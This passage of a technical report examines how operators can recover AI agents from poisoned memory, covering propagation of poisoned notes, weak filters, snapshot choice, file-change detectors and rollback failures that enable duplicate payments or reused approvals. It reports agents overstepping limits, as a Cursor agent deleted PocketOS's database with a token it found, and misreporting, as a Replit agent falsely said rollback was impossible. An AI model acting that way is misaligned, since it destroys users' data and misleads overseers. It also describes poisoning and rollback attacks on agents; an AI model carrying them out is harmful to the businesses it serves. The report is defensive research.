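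Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, in which the original poisoned entries remain in memory, from *propagation*, in which later sessions write the hostile content into new entries or rewrite harmless ones to include it. In their tests with the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned material, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least some of it from propagated entries. If an operator had deleted only the original entries just before those sessions, the agent would still have read the attacker's content.

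The content can also gain authority as it moves. Lin and colleagues note that a lesson distilled from a poisoned entry may rank higher in searches and look more authoritative than the entry did. They cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026) in which an agent's notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. They also cite Shang and colleagues (2026), who studied an agent that builds new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance, and removing all their descendants as well restored more, but not all of it.

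If the invoice company deletes M1 on day 12, S1 still contains account B, in the same text as a correct rule about purchase orders. A log of completed payments would also contain account B. A search for the exact wording of M1 would find neither S1 nor the log, and a search for the account number would miss any plan or summary that only says to pay X "at the new account".

### Plausibility

Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled useful context, such as a preference or a step in a workflow. The agent can then follow the false memory while appearing to do what the user asked, which makes poisoned entries hard to pick out afterwards. In MINJA, malicious and legitimate records overlapped so much in meaning that Dong and colleagues judged filtering by similarity unworkable. They also asked a language model to flag suspicious queries. A prompt written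 for the medical attack caught 131 of 135 attacks on one hospital dataset but none of the 135 shopping attacks. A general prompt caught attacks of every kind, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on that hospital dataset.

Scoring each entry for trustworthiness did no better in tests by Sunil and colleagues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the software rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, 54 of them malicious, and gave all 82 the highest possible score. The MemPoison benchmark also showed that some records are harmful only in combination, which judging entries one at a time can miss.

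*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) explains why two common defences fail. Looking for unusual entries works only if a forgery stands out, but an attacker can make it look ordinary or plant so many copies that they become the norm. A cryptographic signature on each entry proves that an authorised component wrote it, but not that the entry is true.

M1 would pass both checks. Its signature would be valid because the agent wrote it through its normal process. Suppliers do change banks, so a true note about a new account would read the same. To tell a true note from a false one, the company would need information from outside the note, such as a record that the account number came from an emailed PDF, or X's answer to a phone call.

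## Which snapshot can be trusted when the date of compromise is unknown?

On day 12 the invoice company knows that a payment went to the wrong account. It does not yet know when the account number entered the agent's memory, or whether anything else came in with it. If it knew the date, it could restore the newest snapshot from before the attack, which would be clean and lose the least work. Without the date, it needs another reason to trust a snapshot. Incident responders, who clean up after break-ins to computer networks, often have the same problem, and their field has written rules for it.

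### What responders check before they restore

A standard reference in the United States is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It follows the agency's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general list of what an organisation should achieve before, during and after an attack. For the invoice agent, the parts that bear on a restore come to six steps:

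1. Contain the incident so that it stops spreading. The company suspends the agent and blocks its access to the bank.
2. Establish the cause and the extent. Investigators reconstruct the sequence of events and look for signs of the attack in places nobody suspects yet, as well as in the obvious ones.
3. Remove the attacker's way in and anything that would let the attack resume. Here that includes the supplier's PDF and the agent's freedom to take bank details from incoming documents.
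4. Replace credentials, such as the agent's bank login.
5. Check the backup before using it, for signs of the attack and for damaged files.
6. Check the restored system before it goes back to work, and monitor it afterwards.

The order matters because responders can't search a backup well until the investigation has established the cause of the compromise and the traces it leaves. NIST tells responders to search backups for these traces, which it calls "indicators of compromise". For ordinary malware, the trace might be a particular file or network address. For M1, it is mainly the number of account B, which not every descendant contains.

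A clean snapshot is also not enough if the cause of the compromise is still there. Suppose the company restores a copy of the memory from before day 0 but leaves the PDF in the folder where the agent looks for invoices. The agent may read the PDF and store M1 again. In incident response, "known good" therefore describes both the snapshot and the environment it is restored into.

NIST also asks responders to preserve data about the incident. A rollback overwrites the current state, so the company should first copy the poisoned memory somewhere safe. That copy shows what the attacker planted, and it is the only one with everything the agent has legitimately learned since the last snapshot.

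### Why responders often rebuild

NIST lists several recovery methods besides restoring a backup. Responders may rebuild a system from scratch or replace individual files with clean versions, and against a very sophisticated intruder they may have to replace the hardware.

Rebuilding doesn't require knowing when the attack began. A company can reinstall an operating system from its publisher's copy, which the intruder never touched. Customer records have no such outside source, so the company has to check them as it restores them from a backup. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, advises organisations to do this in an isolated environment, where they can clean and test restored systems without reinfecting them.

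Much of an agent can be rebuilt in this way. The model and the agent software come from their makers, and the company may keep its written instructions in a version-control system that the agent can't change. The notes are more difficult because they are stored like data but affect the agent's behaviour much as instructions do, so importing "only the data" can import the attack. On an ordinary server, by contrast, a false entry in a customer table doesn't change how the programs work. The company could leave out all the notes, but whether such a reset avoids the choice of a restore point depends on what the original configuration contains.

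### The odds that a snapshot is old enough

If the investigation can't date the attack, the company can still estimate how likely each snapshot is to predate it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside a company.

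A median alone does not give the odds for every age, so the calculation needs an assumed distribution. The simplest is the exponential, in which the share of attacks still undiscovered halves every *m* days, where *m* is the median. The chance that an attack has gone unnoticed for more than *a* days is then 2^(−*a*/*m*). A snapshot that is *a* days old when the company discovers the attack predates it only if the dwell time was shorter than *a*, so:

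P(snapshot predates the compromise) = 1 − 2^(−*a*/*m*)

The last column of the table assumes that the agent saves two legitimate notes a day, a figure invented for the example.

| Age of snapshot | Predates the compromise, median 14 days | Predates the compromise, median 122 days | Legitimate notes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29% | 4% | 14 |
| 30 days | 77% | 16% | 60 |
| 60 days | 95% | 29% | 120 |

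The invoice company's oldest snapshot was seven days old, and none of its snapshots were clean. Given the 14-day median, a company that keeps only seven nights of snapshots has no clean one in about seven out of ten cases.

Adding dollar costs to the same formula gives an estimate of how far back to go. Suppose re-entering a lost note costs $10, and restoring a poisoned snapshot leads to one more payment of $4,800. The expected cost in dollars of restoring a snapshot *a* days old is then 20*a* + 4,800 × 2^(−*a*/*m*). With a 14-day median, this is lowest at about 50 days, at roughly $1,400, compared with $4,800 for keeping the current memory. With a 122-day median, the best age is similar, about 55 days, but the expected cost is about $4,600. Guessing how far back to go is therefore reasonable against an attack that people usually notice within weeks, but hardly better than keeping the current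 memory if the attack usually goes unnoticed for months.

### How far to trust those odds

The exponential distribution is an assumption, and it fits Mandiant's own cases badly. Mandiant reports that attacks involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment, had an average dwell time of 393 days. If dwell times followed an exponential distribution with a median of 14 days, fewer than one intrusion in 200 million would last that long. Real attacks are a mixture of quick and very slow ones, so the 95% in the table is probably too optimistic.

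The figures also describe intrusions into company networks, not poisoned agent memories. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the victim first heard of the attack from the attacker, who wanted to be paid. An attacker who wants an agent to keep sending money to account B, by contrast, has a strong reason to stay hidden, and the false note may go unused between bills. The dwell time of poisoned memory may therefore be longer than 14 days, but the network data isn't enough to establish that.

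The formula covers only the discovered compromise, so a snapshot from before M1 may still contain a different false note that nobody has noticed.

An actual date is therefore much more useful than an estimate. If investigators find that M1 came from a PDF the agent opened on day 0, they no longer need the odds for M1 and can rule out every snapshot from day 0 onwards. But they need records that go back far enough. Mandiant notes that many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which is too short to find how a 393-day intrusion began. The invoice company could have the same problem if it deletes its agent's session transcripts on a schedule.

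### Can the computer's own records date the attack?

The operating system can record every change to the files of an agent that runs on a user's machine. Chen and colleagues tested whether these records distinguish attacks from normal work. They assumed that an attacker could already influence the agent, for instance through a hostile document, but that the operating system and the defensive software were still trustworthy.

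The difficulty is that the agent itself writes both kinds of change. Suppose the invoice agent keeps its notes in a single file. Whether it saves M1 or M2, the operating system detects the agent's user account adding a short line to that file. Chen and colleagues state this formally. Let π(*x*) be everything a defence can observe about an operation *x*, such as who performed it, on which file, and how large the change was. If an attack *a* and a legitimate update *l* have π(*a*) = π(*l*), then a defence that relies only on those observations must allow both or block both.

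In the researchers' tests of access controls, two ways of making the memory file read-only still let the agent delete or replace it. Three stronger controls blocked all six methods of changing the file that the researchers tried, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved.

Chen and colleagues then tested nine detectors, which monitor without blocking, on 55 attacks and on 60 ordinary runs of an agent doing coding, research, operations and general office work. The agent changed its own memory, instructions or configuration in 32 of the 60 ordinary runs. The table shows six of the detectors.

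| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any change in the agent's own files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Rules about which program may change those files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of system calls | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual patterns in which programs touched which files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
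| Statistics for each kind of work | Writes of unusual size or timing | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Decision tree | Learned combinations of size, timing and file type | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

UNICORN has smaller totals because it could not process every run. The last two detectors apply only to writes with a measurable size, which excludes 32 attacks, such as those that deleted a file or changed its permissions. The decision tree raised the fewest false alarms but caught only 15 of the 55 attacks.

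AIDE's ordinary alarms came from exactly the 32 runs in which the agent had changed its own files, so they did not distinguish attacks from other changes. On the invoice agent's machine, AIDE would have raised identical alarms when the agent saved M1 on day 0 and M2 on day 4. A company that used the first alarm to choose its restore point would go back to day 0, when the agent first learned anything.

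The records are more useful once a person has found the bad entry. In 21 attacks where hostile text reached the agent's files, the system's records always identified the file and showed that the agent had written to it. In 13 of the 21, the text came from a file on the machine, and the records linked that file to the later write in 12. In the other eight, the text came through a user's message or over the network, so there was no file to trace. Ordinary updates produced the same kinds of links, so the links can't reveal an attack by themselves. But if X confirms by phone that account B is not its own, the company could use records like these to find out when the agent wrote M1 and perhaps which document it had read first.

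These results cover one agent program and four kinds of work, and the 60 runs used only 20 different ordinary tasks. The false-alarm rates would probably differ elsewhere. The argument about identical observations doesn't depend on those rates, and it doesn't rule out better defences that use more information. For example, Chen and colleagues suggest making every change to memory pass through a separate, trusted program, so that saving a note becomes a separate decision.

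### Backups that the agent can delete

A snapshot also has to survive until someone needs it. Chen and colleagues compared backups stored under the agent's own user account with backups stored under a separate account that the agent had no permission to change. Both kinds restored the agent's files when an attack only corrupted those files, but only the separate backups survived when the attack also destroyed any backup the agent could reach. In a further test of eight attacks, the separate backups restored the exact original bytes every time.

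Each restore in the comparison lost one legitimate update only because the researchers had added exactly one after making the snapshot. To see how much a restore might lose in practice, they counted changes in 236 ordinary sessions. The agent changed about one of its own state files per session on average. The average ranged from 0.15 in coding work to 2.09 in operations work, where the agent often adjusted its settings. Multiplying these averages by the number of sessions since a snapshot would overstate the number of files affected, because later sessions often change the same file again.

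The restores worked because the researchers already knew which snapshot was good. They did not study how to estimate when the corruption began.

Backups can be lost along with the original data if both are stored in the same place. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted that database while working on a task in a test environment. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave authority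 to delete production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups, which Railway stored inside the same volume.

The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old, and the company restored it. Rental firms then had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Stripe, the payment company, went on billing some newer clients who had no account in the restored database. Crane expected that mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

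He published this account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. A few days later, Railway's Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware also reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours.

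So the early reports that PocketOS had permanently lost three months of data were wrong, although the disruption was real. Much as in the laboratory, the backups that shared the volume were lost and the offsite copies were usable. Human attackers target backups deliberately. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that delete backups from cloud storage so that victims can't recover without paying, and recommends keeping backups on a separate login system and in storage that does not allow changes.

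Choosing a snapshot was easier after the PocketOS deletion than after a poisoning, because everyone knew when the damage happened and the newest surviving copy was the right one. Offsite storage would also have protected the invoice company's snapshots, but they would still have contained M1.

### The agent's own account of what can be restored

In the other well-known case, from July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted the production database of the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin said he had been told that rollback did not cover databases and that every version was gone. He then reported, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

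Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore for a whole project. The Stack criticised Lemkin for believing the agent.

The criticism is a little harsh on a customer in an emergency, but the point is sound. A language model can give a confident answer about backups without having looked at the backup system. A company that believes a false claim that its data can't be restored may rebuild from a much older copy or overwrite data it could have saved. The company can check by consulting the hosting provider and its documentation, and by trying a restore on a separate copy. According to Replit's current documentation, for example, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the development database along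 with the code.

The same caution applies to asking a poisoned agent whether its memory is clean. The invoice agent would check its notes, find that M1 and S1 match on account B, and report no problem.

### Restoring the whole memory at any point

The company's nightly copies are also too far apart. Even if the company still had the snapshot from the night before day 0, restoring it would lose everything the agent had saved on day 0 before it opened the PDF. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by saving a snapshot of the entire memory every time the agent writes to it. They built the system into Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source framework for agents.

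For each write, ChronoMem adds the change to a permanent log, saves the resulting memory as a new version, and attaches a short description of what changed. A pointer marks the current version, and the agent reads only from that version. To roll back, ChronoMem loads an older version, moves the pointer to it, and deletes the versions that came after. If the agent uses a separate search index, ChronoMem tries to update it afterwards but does not guarantee success. An operator removing poisoned text should therefore check that a search no longer returns it.

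Users can choose a version by its number or ask in ordinary language, for example to go back to before a certain trip. For requests in ordinary language, ChronoMem searches the descriptions of the changes by keyword and by meaning, merges the two rankings, and uses another model to reorder the best candidates.

Su and colleagues tested this on two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench. The agent took in a whole conversation, received a request to go back to an earlier point, and then answered questions as if the later part had never happened. On LoCoMo, the software's first choice of version to return to was exactly right in 20.5% of cases, and the right version was among its top five candidates in 38.9%. On MemoryAgentBench, the first choice was right in 33.4% of cases according to the paper's table, or 39.4% according to its text.

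The answers improved after a rollback. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models tested. The LoCoMo score measures how much the agent's answers overlap with the correct ones, and the other score is accuracy.

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the full history and tell it to ignore the later part | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Search the unchanged memory for relevant passages | 28.9% | 35.5% |
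| Restore an earlier version with ChronoMem | 36.1% | 53.8% |

Models in these tests were poor at ignoring information they could still see, and removing it from memory worked better. This is a reason to remove M1 rather than leave it in place with a note telling the agent to disregard it. The absolute scores are still low, partly because ChronoMem often restored the wrong version.

The experiments didn't involve an attacker, and a poisoning would make the choice of version harder. Su and colleagues built their requests from facts in the conversation, such as "undo the update about" a named subject, and dropped any request that did not point to a single moment. The invoice company could make such a request only after it had identified M1. Before that, it could only ask for the last version without malicious content, and the descriptions of the changes don't show which version that is. M1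 would presumably be described as an update to X's bank details.

The direction of an error also matters more after an attack. One of the paper's measures gives credit for choosing a version close to the right one, whether slightly too early or slightly too late. Either may be good enough for someone undoing a change of plan. For the invoice company, a version one write too early loses a single note, but a version one write too late contains M1.

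If the company did know that M1 was the first bad write, it could use ChronoMem to restore the memory to its exact state before M1. Lin and colleagues point out that restoring a whole memory this way does not require a record of which entries came from which. The restore would remove S1 along with M1, even if nobody knew the two were connected. It would also remove M2 and every other legitimate note from the twelve days, which is the main reason to try selective repair instead.

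An old version can also contain things the company has since had good reason to remove. Lin and colleagues warn that a restore may conflict with a later request to erase data. If a supplier's employee asked on day 3 for the agent to delete their phone number, a memory from before day 0 would still contain it. The company would have to reapply its deletion requests before letting the agent use the restored memory.

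## Is a faithfully restored checkpoint safe to resume?

Even if the invoice company still had a snapshot from before day 0, an agent restored from it would not know which bills it had paid since then. Wu and colleagues argue that this problem is general, and that a correct restore can leave an agent in a situation that could never have arisen without the rollback.

### Execution continuity

In their model, introduced earlier, a rollback restores only the components in *K*. The other components may be newer or older than the checkpoint, and the outside world, *W*, keeps its current state.

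Execution continuity requires that the states, decisions, assumptions and effects that matter for security fit some valid history in which the agent followed its workflow and nobody rolled anything back. The state from which the agent resumes can break this requirement, for instance if it combines a passing test result with an untested file. The agent's next step can also break it. The state just before a payment can occur in a valid history, but if the agent returns to it after paying, it can pay twice on one approval.

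### Five failures

Wu and colleagues describe five ways in which a rollback can break execution continuity. None of them requires anyone to tamper with the checkpoint.

*Missing state* occurs when the rest of the task depends on a component outside *K*, and that component comes back in a different state from the one it had at the checkpoint. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and saves the note "validated", but the checkpoint omits the temporary workspace that holds the file. After a crash, the system rebuilds the workspace from its original template, and the agent then deploys a file it has never checked.

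A checkpoint has *inconsistent state* when it includes all the right components but from incompatible moments, so it is not a consistent cut. For example, an agent might fix a vulnerable file and then test it. If the restored conversation dates from after the test but the restored file dates from before the fix, the agent may submit the vulnerable file as tested.

A restored state can also rest on *outdated assumptions*. Wu and colleagues define Γ(*s*, *W*) as 1 if the assumptions in the saved state *s* are true of the outside world *W*, and 0 otherwise. The value is 1 when the software makes the checkpoint but may be 0 by the rollback. Their example is a saved list of employees who may receive confidential documents. If one of them leaves the company and a rollback then restores the old list, the agent will send documents to a former employee.

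After a restore, the agent repeats the steps that came after the checkpoint, and they may turn out differently (*divergent replay*). An approval given for one course of action may then remain valid for another. Rollbacks also allow repeated attempts, so if a release depends on a random selection of tests, somebody can keep rolling back until the selection misses the defect.

*Forgotten effects* occur when an action changes *W* and the rollback erases the agent's record of that action. For example, an agent may ask a cloud service for a new access credential and crash before recording which one it received. After the rollback, it requests another and manages only that one, while the first remains active and untracked.

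### Three attacks

Wu and colleagues turned three of these failures into working attacks. In each one, a genuine judgment ends up applying to the wrong thing.

The attack on Hermes is a case of missing state. It uses a malicious skill, which is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. The skill tells the agent to remove malware from a software project, run a security check, and then load a file that isn't there. Hermes automatically saves a checkpoint of the project just before the agent removes the malware. When the missing file interrupts the work, the skill recommends rolling back to that checkpoint. The user agrees, and the malware returns, but the agent still has the passing result from the check of the cleaned project, so it releases the infected one.

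The agent Cline was asked to migrate a mailbox, with a disposable mailbox for tests and a real one that it was only supposed to inspect. The mail service applied each command to whichever mailbox Cline had selected last. Cline created a forwarding rule in the test mailbox and then selected the real one. A tool controlled by an attacker then reported an error, and the user restored Cline's task history to just before it created the rule. Cline repeated the command. The test mailbox was selected in the restored history, but the service still had the real one selected, so it began forwarding real mail under a permission that covered only the test mailbox.

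In LangGraph, the attack produced a double payment. A user approved an invoice, and the agent paid it and asked a remote service for the receipt. Both actions belonged to the same step, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint only when a step is complete. The attacker controlled the receipt service and made it fail, so LangGraph resumed from the checkpoint before the payment, where the approval was still unused. Because the rollback had erased the record of the first payment, the agent paid again, although the user had approved only one payment.

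### How common are the failures?

To measure this, Wu and colleagues ran 347 cases from two benchmarks, TerminalBench and AgentBench, on each of five frameworks, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own rollback function and checked for each failure. The table gives the share of runs in which they found each failure.

| Framework | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Outdated assumptions | Divergent replay | Forgotten effects |
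|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

E2B avoided missing and inconsistent state because it captures a machine's disk and working memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI leave out workspace files. Hermes and Cline can restore the files to one moment and leave the conversation at another. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a security ranking, because the frameworks save checkpoints at different times. CrewAI's checkpoints, for example, showed no outdated assumptions because they were saved at the start of a task, before the agent had looked at anything outside.

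The low rate of forgotten effects, 2.3%, comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Most involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. The rate is therefore weak evidence about an agent that pays bills.

AI agents using DeepSeek-v4 did most of the labelling. They ran the tasks, worked out which states depended on which, flagged possible failures and confirmed them with real rollbacks. They counted a state or output as security-relevant if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Under this broad definition, the 67.7% for divergent replay means that reruns often differed in some way that mattered to the task. It does not show that an attacker could exploit two rollbacks in three.

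The researchers also labelled every case by hand. Against those labels, 98.7% of the failures the software reported were correct, and it found 99.9% of all failures, though it missed one in ten of the forgotten effects. This is good evidence that the software applied the definitions properly, but it doesn't test the definitions. They also built attacks for 30 of the confirmed failures, and all 30 worked, but the attacker could write some of the agent's instructions.

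The runs contained 1,357 phrases whose meaning depends on when or where someone reads them, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). After a rollback, "now" refers to a different time. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual date, version or object instead, which should be easy.

### Should an agent record an action before or after taking it?

Wu and colleagues tested whether saving an agent's progress at the right moment prevents forgotten effects. They used 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources. They built two versions of each workflow and made the agent fail after the action but before its completion was recorded.

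When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 cases. This order risks repeating an action the agent has no record of. When it recorded completion first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened. Every test crash was deliberately placed between the two steps, so these figures don't show how often real crashes happen there. They do show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The agent also needs help from the service it is using, such as a way to recognise a repeated request or look up what happened.

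Even a complete record doesn't help if the framework doesn't use it when resuming. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tests how five frameworks resume interrupted work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a run restored from a checkpoint does not repeat completed work. But when Khan let one step finish in version 1.15.2, made the next one fail, and restored the checkpoint, CrewAI ran the finished step again. Its saved state looked correct afterwards, and only a separate log of outside actions showed the duplicate. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

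### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against repeated requests is an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request. The receiving service stores the code with the result. If another request arrives with the same code, the service returns the earlier result without acting again. This lets a customer's software safely resend a payment request when the reply gets lost.

This depends on the sender reusing the same key. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that has to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, sends the transfer, and contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent generates a new reference number. The bank has no record of this number and treats the request as a new transfer, so Bob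 receives $1,000 in total. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. They conclude that agents inevitably produce different requests after a restore, which is a broader claim than the trials support. An ordinary program would also pay twice if it drew a new random number after restarting, and programmers avoid this by saving the number before sending the request. A language model may also change other parts of the request, such as the description of the payment, so a service that compares whole requests may fail to recognise the repeat.

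*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) provides evidence that agents handle keys well when they can still see them. In 25,930 test runs with simulated services, nine models faced timeouts, duplicate deliveries and other faults. One set of tests covered requests that seemed to have failed but went through later. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Retries did cause duplicates in 68% of the 56 cases where the agent had sent no key the first time, and in both cases where it made up a new one. Offering keys for every action that changed something reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall.

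So agents don't always reword an ordinary retry. But Li's agents still had their first attempt in the conversation. A rollback to before the payment removes that attempt, including its key.

Software outside the model can calculate the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the period when the action takes place. An agent that has lost its memory would then produce the same key if the contents and period are the same. But the invoice agent might describe the payment differently, and a restore on day 12 may fall in a later period than a payment on day 9.

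Some services don't accept keys, and others accept them but don't always require them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a key for checkout requests over its ordinary web interface but not over MCP, a standard through which agents call tools.

### Approvals that return

A rollback can also restore a permission that the agent has already used. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a manager issues a single-use approval to delete Alice's data, and the agent deletes the data. A malicious employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, before the agent had used it, and tells it to delete Bob's data.

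Whether a restored agent can reuse an approval depends on how the receiving service checks approvals. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice on a service that checked only for a valid signature, and it worked both times. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two trials are few, but the result follows from the design, because using an approval doesn't change its signature. The list protects against reuse because it is outside the recovery boundary. If the rollback also restored the list, the approval would appear unused. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report of this problem in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, where a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot.

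Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built and tested a fuller version of such a list in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. Their starting point is that agents often ask for the same action twice. In 10,152 runs where the outcome of an action was uncertain, agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of cases. If the system issues a new single-use approval for each request, the action happens twice even though every approval is valid.

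The CapLease system therefore keeps one lasting record of each user decision and the action the user agreed to. A repeated request leads back to this record, even if reworded, as long as the software recognises it as the same action. With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent requests it failed to match fell from 13.9% to 0.9%. No used approval became usable again in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process. The guarantee assumes that nobody rolls back the record itself. To prevent duplicate effects as well as duplicate approvals, the receiving service must also honour idempotency keys.

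Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, apply the same principle to the whole agent. They treat a restored agent as a new one with old contents. It gets a new identity and a new decision about what it may do, and it does not get back anything its predecessor used up. An operator can then trust an old copy's contents without accepting its old permissions. Their proof requires every protected action to pass through software that the agent cannot change or bypass.

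An approval can be out of date even if the agent has never used it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) found that two toolkits, LangChain's approval software and the OpenHands SDK, don't reread the approval policy when an approved action runs. If an operator restores a checkpoint with an approved payment still waiting, the payment may go ahead under a rule the company has since changed.

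A single approval can also trigger an action several times without a return to an earlier checkpoint. Khan had up to 16 processes answer the same pending LangGraph approval at once. With 16 processes, the approved action ran 16 times in each of ten repetitions. Khan's fix, an optional part of a package called REMIT, records the approval as used in a shared database, then lets one process continue and rejects the others before they act.

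### Replay or fork

Zheng and colleagues propose a system called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log and choose one of three responses:

- If the request has the same purpose and differs only in details such as its reference number, ACRFence returns the logged result without repeating the action. This is the replay.
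- If the purpose is different, for instance because the money would go to someone else, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier action. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of its history, which is the fork.
- If the request relies on a used approval, ACRFence tells the agent so before the request goes out.

The paper tested the attacks but did not implement ACRFence. The comparison is the uncertain part, because the small model could misjudge a request or an attacker could mislead it. For example, two monthly bills for the same amount from the same supplier look much like one bill repeated.

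A log also may not show whether an action that the agent started but never confirmed actually happened. Song Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments. In 200 tests involving a crash or a repeated request, simple set-ups repeated the action 117 times. A set-up with a log, stable keys and a way to check with the receiving service never repeated it. With only the checking switched off, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. The safer set-up had about a seventh of the throughput of the simplest one.

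In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) compared four ways of handling an interrupted refund. They ran each through the same 42 sequences of events on LangGraph and on Temporal, a system for resuming interrupted programs. The results were identical on the two systems.

| What the software does after an interruption | Sequences handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Sends the refund again with a new key | 30 of 42 |
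| Checks that it still has permission, then sends again with a new key | 36 of 42 |
| Sends again with the original key | 31 of 42 |
| Looks up the earlier request and never sends again | 42 of 42 |

Reusing the original key failed when the service didn't support keys or had stopped honouring that one, and when the agent had since lost permission. Looking up the earlier request did best, partly because the software could record an outcome as unknown and keep the money reserved, which it did in 6 of the 42 sequences. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote all four policies and the test, so the scores aren't ratings of the two products, but they do show that neither a valid permission nor a stable key is enough on its own.

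A lookup can also mislead, because the service may correctly report that no payment exists and then receive the original order a minute later. Li proves that if a request may still be in transit, with no known limit on how long it can take, no amount of checking can guarantee that a retry is safe.

### The invoice agent restored to before day 0

For the invoice company, restoring a clean snapshot from before day 0 would produce several of the failures that Wu and colleagues describe.

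Suppose the agent also paid another supplier, Y, $900 on day 6, in a payment unrelated to the attack. The restored agent has no record of it. If Y's bill is still in the folder, the agent may pay it again under a new reference number, so the bank won't recognise the duplicate. The same could happen with every bill the agent paid during the twelve days, and the restore could then cost more than the fraud.

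The agent has already paid X's bill, but the money went to account B. If the bill was genuine, the company still owes X $4,800 and perhaps should pay again, to account A. The restored agent would make that second payment without any sign that the first had gone to the wrong account, and nobody would have decided whether to pay X before trying to recover the money.

The old approval limit would also apply again, so if the user lowered it on day 4, the agent could make payments that the user no longer allows without review. Since the vendor register lists account B as X's, an agent that looks up X's details there would get the attacker's account number.

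Something like ACRFence would help with both payments, if it worked as described and its log went back far enough. It would return the old receipt for Y's bill. It would block the new payment to X because the recipient had changed, and show that $4,800 had already gone to account B.

Without such a system, the company can do the same work by hand before the agent resumes. It would list everything the agent did after the snapshot, using bank statements and sent mail instead of the agent's own notes, and mark each bill as paid, unpaid or uncertain. It would also cancel any unused approvals in the old copy and enter the current limit. If someone copies the line "paid X at account B" from the payment log into the clean memory, the agent will again have a note linking X to the attacker's account. The entry should instead record that the payment on day 9 went to a fraudulent account and that a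 person will decide what to do about X's bill.

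## Can only the attacker's influence be removed from memory?

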